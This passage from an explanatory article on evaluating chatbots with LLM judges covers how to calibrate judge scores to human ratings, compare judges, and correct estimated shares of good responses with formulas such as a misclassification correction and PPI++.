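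The slope b shows how strongly human ratings follow z, and the cut-offs aₖ show where people divide one rating from the next. On a five-point scale, the model has only four cut-offs and a slope to estimate, so it can be fitted with few ratings.

The researchers fitted the model to between 20 and 320 human ratings for each of six judges. Averaged over the judges, it predicted people's ratings and preferences more accurately than the raw probabilities did, and its probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. An ordinary logistic regression on the raw probabilities also improved on them, but did clearly worse than the new model on one of the two datasets.

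They also put up to 80 of the rated items into the judge's prompt as examples, but this improved the results only slightly. They tried it with only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one split of the data. The small improvement doesn't contradict the large gain that Plátek and colleagues got from two examples with ChatGPT, because their study measured rank correlation. Most of the measures here assess whether the probabilities are correct, which the conversion was designed to ensure.

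If the probabilities are the same for every response, z is constant, and the model predicts the same mix of human ratings for each. The researchers can then add other features of the response, such as its length or the amount of bold text. They meant these features to reveal how judges differ from people. On both datasets, people valued length more than the judges did, and on one they also valued creativity more. Adding the features somewhat improved the predicted probabilities.

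Such features add new information, so they can separate responses that the judge has tied. The separation is meaningful only if the feature is related to the quality being scored. A count of misspelt words might help with grammaticality, but length probably has little to do with it.

### Asking the judge eight more questions

A correction can also use the judge's answers to other questions. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions, each in a separate call, about conversations between users and a technical help system. One was about the user's overall satisfaction, and the others covered matters such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations. A small neural network then used the probabilities of all the answers to predict how a particular annotator would rate the conversation from 1 to 4.

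The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 artificial conversations and tested it on 223 real conversations, which the annotators had held themselves. The table gives results for overall satisfaction.

| Prediction | Typical error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's printed answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Judge's weighted mean | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Average training rating for every conversation | 0.82 | undefined |
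| Network using one question | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The judge's uncorrected answers had a larger error than a constant prediction. Correcting only its answer to the satisfaction question barely improved on the constant, but also using its answers to the other eight questions reduced the error a lot.

The network's error on the artificial conversations is puzzlingly low, though. It was 0.40, compared with 0.82 for a constant prediction, while the network's correlation was 0.40. If all three figures cover the same ratings pooled together, a correlation of 0.40 could lower the error only to about 0.75. The correlations may instead be averages within annotators, in which case much of the reduction in error comes from learning how harsh each annotator is. Consistent with this, removing the parts of the network specific to each annotator raised the error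 on real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60. The correlation is the safer guide to how well the network tells good conversations from bad ones.

Asking the judge extra questions could help when one of its scores is nearly constant. The judge's weighted means for redundancy correlated at 0.03 with the annotators' ratings, while the network's predictions, which used the answers to all nine questions, correlated at 0.28. A developer whose judge gives everything a 5 for grammaticality could likewise predict human grammar ratings from its scores for relevance and naturalness. As with the Lisbon team's ChatGPT ratings, these predictions might agree with people's ratings fairly well without detecting any grammar errors. She could test this by comparing the predictions for her 20 clean responses with those for the damaged copies.

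### Comparing judges and keeping a threshold

When a judge's scores do vary, conversion makes it easier to replace one judge with another. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the average error of GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small open model, was about 0.14 points larger than GPT-5's before conversion and 0.02 points larger afterwards, averaged over all the conversion methods. A small error on the human scale doesn't guarantee an equally good ranking, so anyone switching to the cheaper judge should compare the rank correlations too.

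Conversion also lets a developer keep the same threshold when the judge changes. Suppose she has people review every response that scores below 3, and a new version of the judge scores responses half a point lower. Without conversion, the reviewers would get many more responses even if quality hadn't changed. She can convert the new scores or move the threshold, which has the same effect. With a near-constant judge, she can't choose how many responses to review, because no threshold can divide a group of tied scores.

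She doesn't need many ratings for this. Using 100% of the available ratings instead of 10% reduced the average error by only 4.3% for a method fitted to all its ratings at once. After 100 ratings, methods that updated with each new rating were typically about 9% worse than their best result, and after 200 they were 5% to 6% worse. But the ratings have to concern one clearly defined quality. None of the methods did well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset where every task has its own scoring guide.

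### Correcting an average

Often the developer needs only the share of good responses. She can correct that share without correcting any single score, if she knows how often the judge errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

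Here p̂ is the share of responses that the judge calls good, q₁ is the share of good responses that it passes, and q₀ is the share of flawed responses that it catches. If a judge passes 98% of good responses, catches 60% of flawed ones and calls 92% of all responses good, the corrected share is 0.52/0.58, or about 90%.

A judge that calls every response good passes all the good ones and catches none of the flawed ones, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires a nonzero denominator.

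A denominator close to zero is nearly as bad. If the judge that caught one of 10 flawed responses and passed all 90 good ones marks down 1% of a new batch, the formula estimates that 10% of the batch is flawed. But the 95% confidence interval for the judge's catch rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. With a catch rate of 45%, only about 2% of the batch would be flawed, and with a catch rate of 1%, all of it would be.

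Even with a decent judge, it may be better to use the human ratings directly. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using a judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human ratings alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and flawed responses, the condition implies that it needs an accuracy of at least 85%, and about 93% if 90% of responses are good. None of the seven judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbots met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

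Correction is riskier when the developer compares two chatbots, because a judge may catch a larger share of one chatbot's flaws than of the other's. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023) addresses errors in comparisons between systems, including dialogue systems. Suppose 20% of chatbot A's responses are flawed and the judge catches 20% of those, while 10% of B's are flawed and it catches 60%. The judge marks down 4% of A's responses and 6% of B's, so B looks slightly worse even though it is better. If the developer measures the catch rate on A alone and uses it for both, the corrected shares are 20% for A and 30% for B, which makes B look worse by 10 percentage points instead of 2.

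Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models' answers to biology questions and found that a correction using the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. One judge's q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on shared ones.

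A method called PPI++ copes better with weak judges. It starts from the average of the human ratings and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average on the new responses and its average on the human-rated ones:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{rated}})$$

The weight λ is larger when the judge's scores follow the human ratings more closely. The human-rated responses must come from the chatbot under evaluation, so comparing two chatbots requires two sets of ratings. If the judge calls every response good, both of its averages are 1 and the adjustment is zero. The developer's estimate is then the average of the human ratings already collected.
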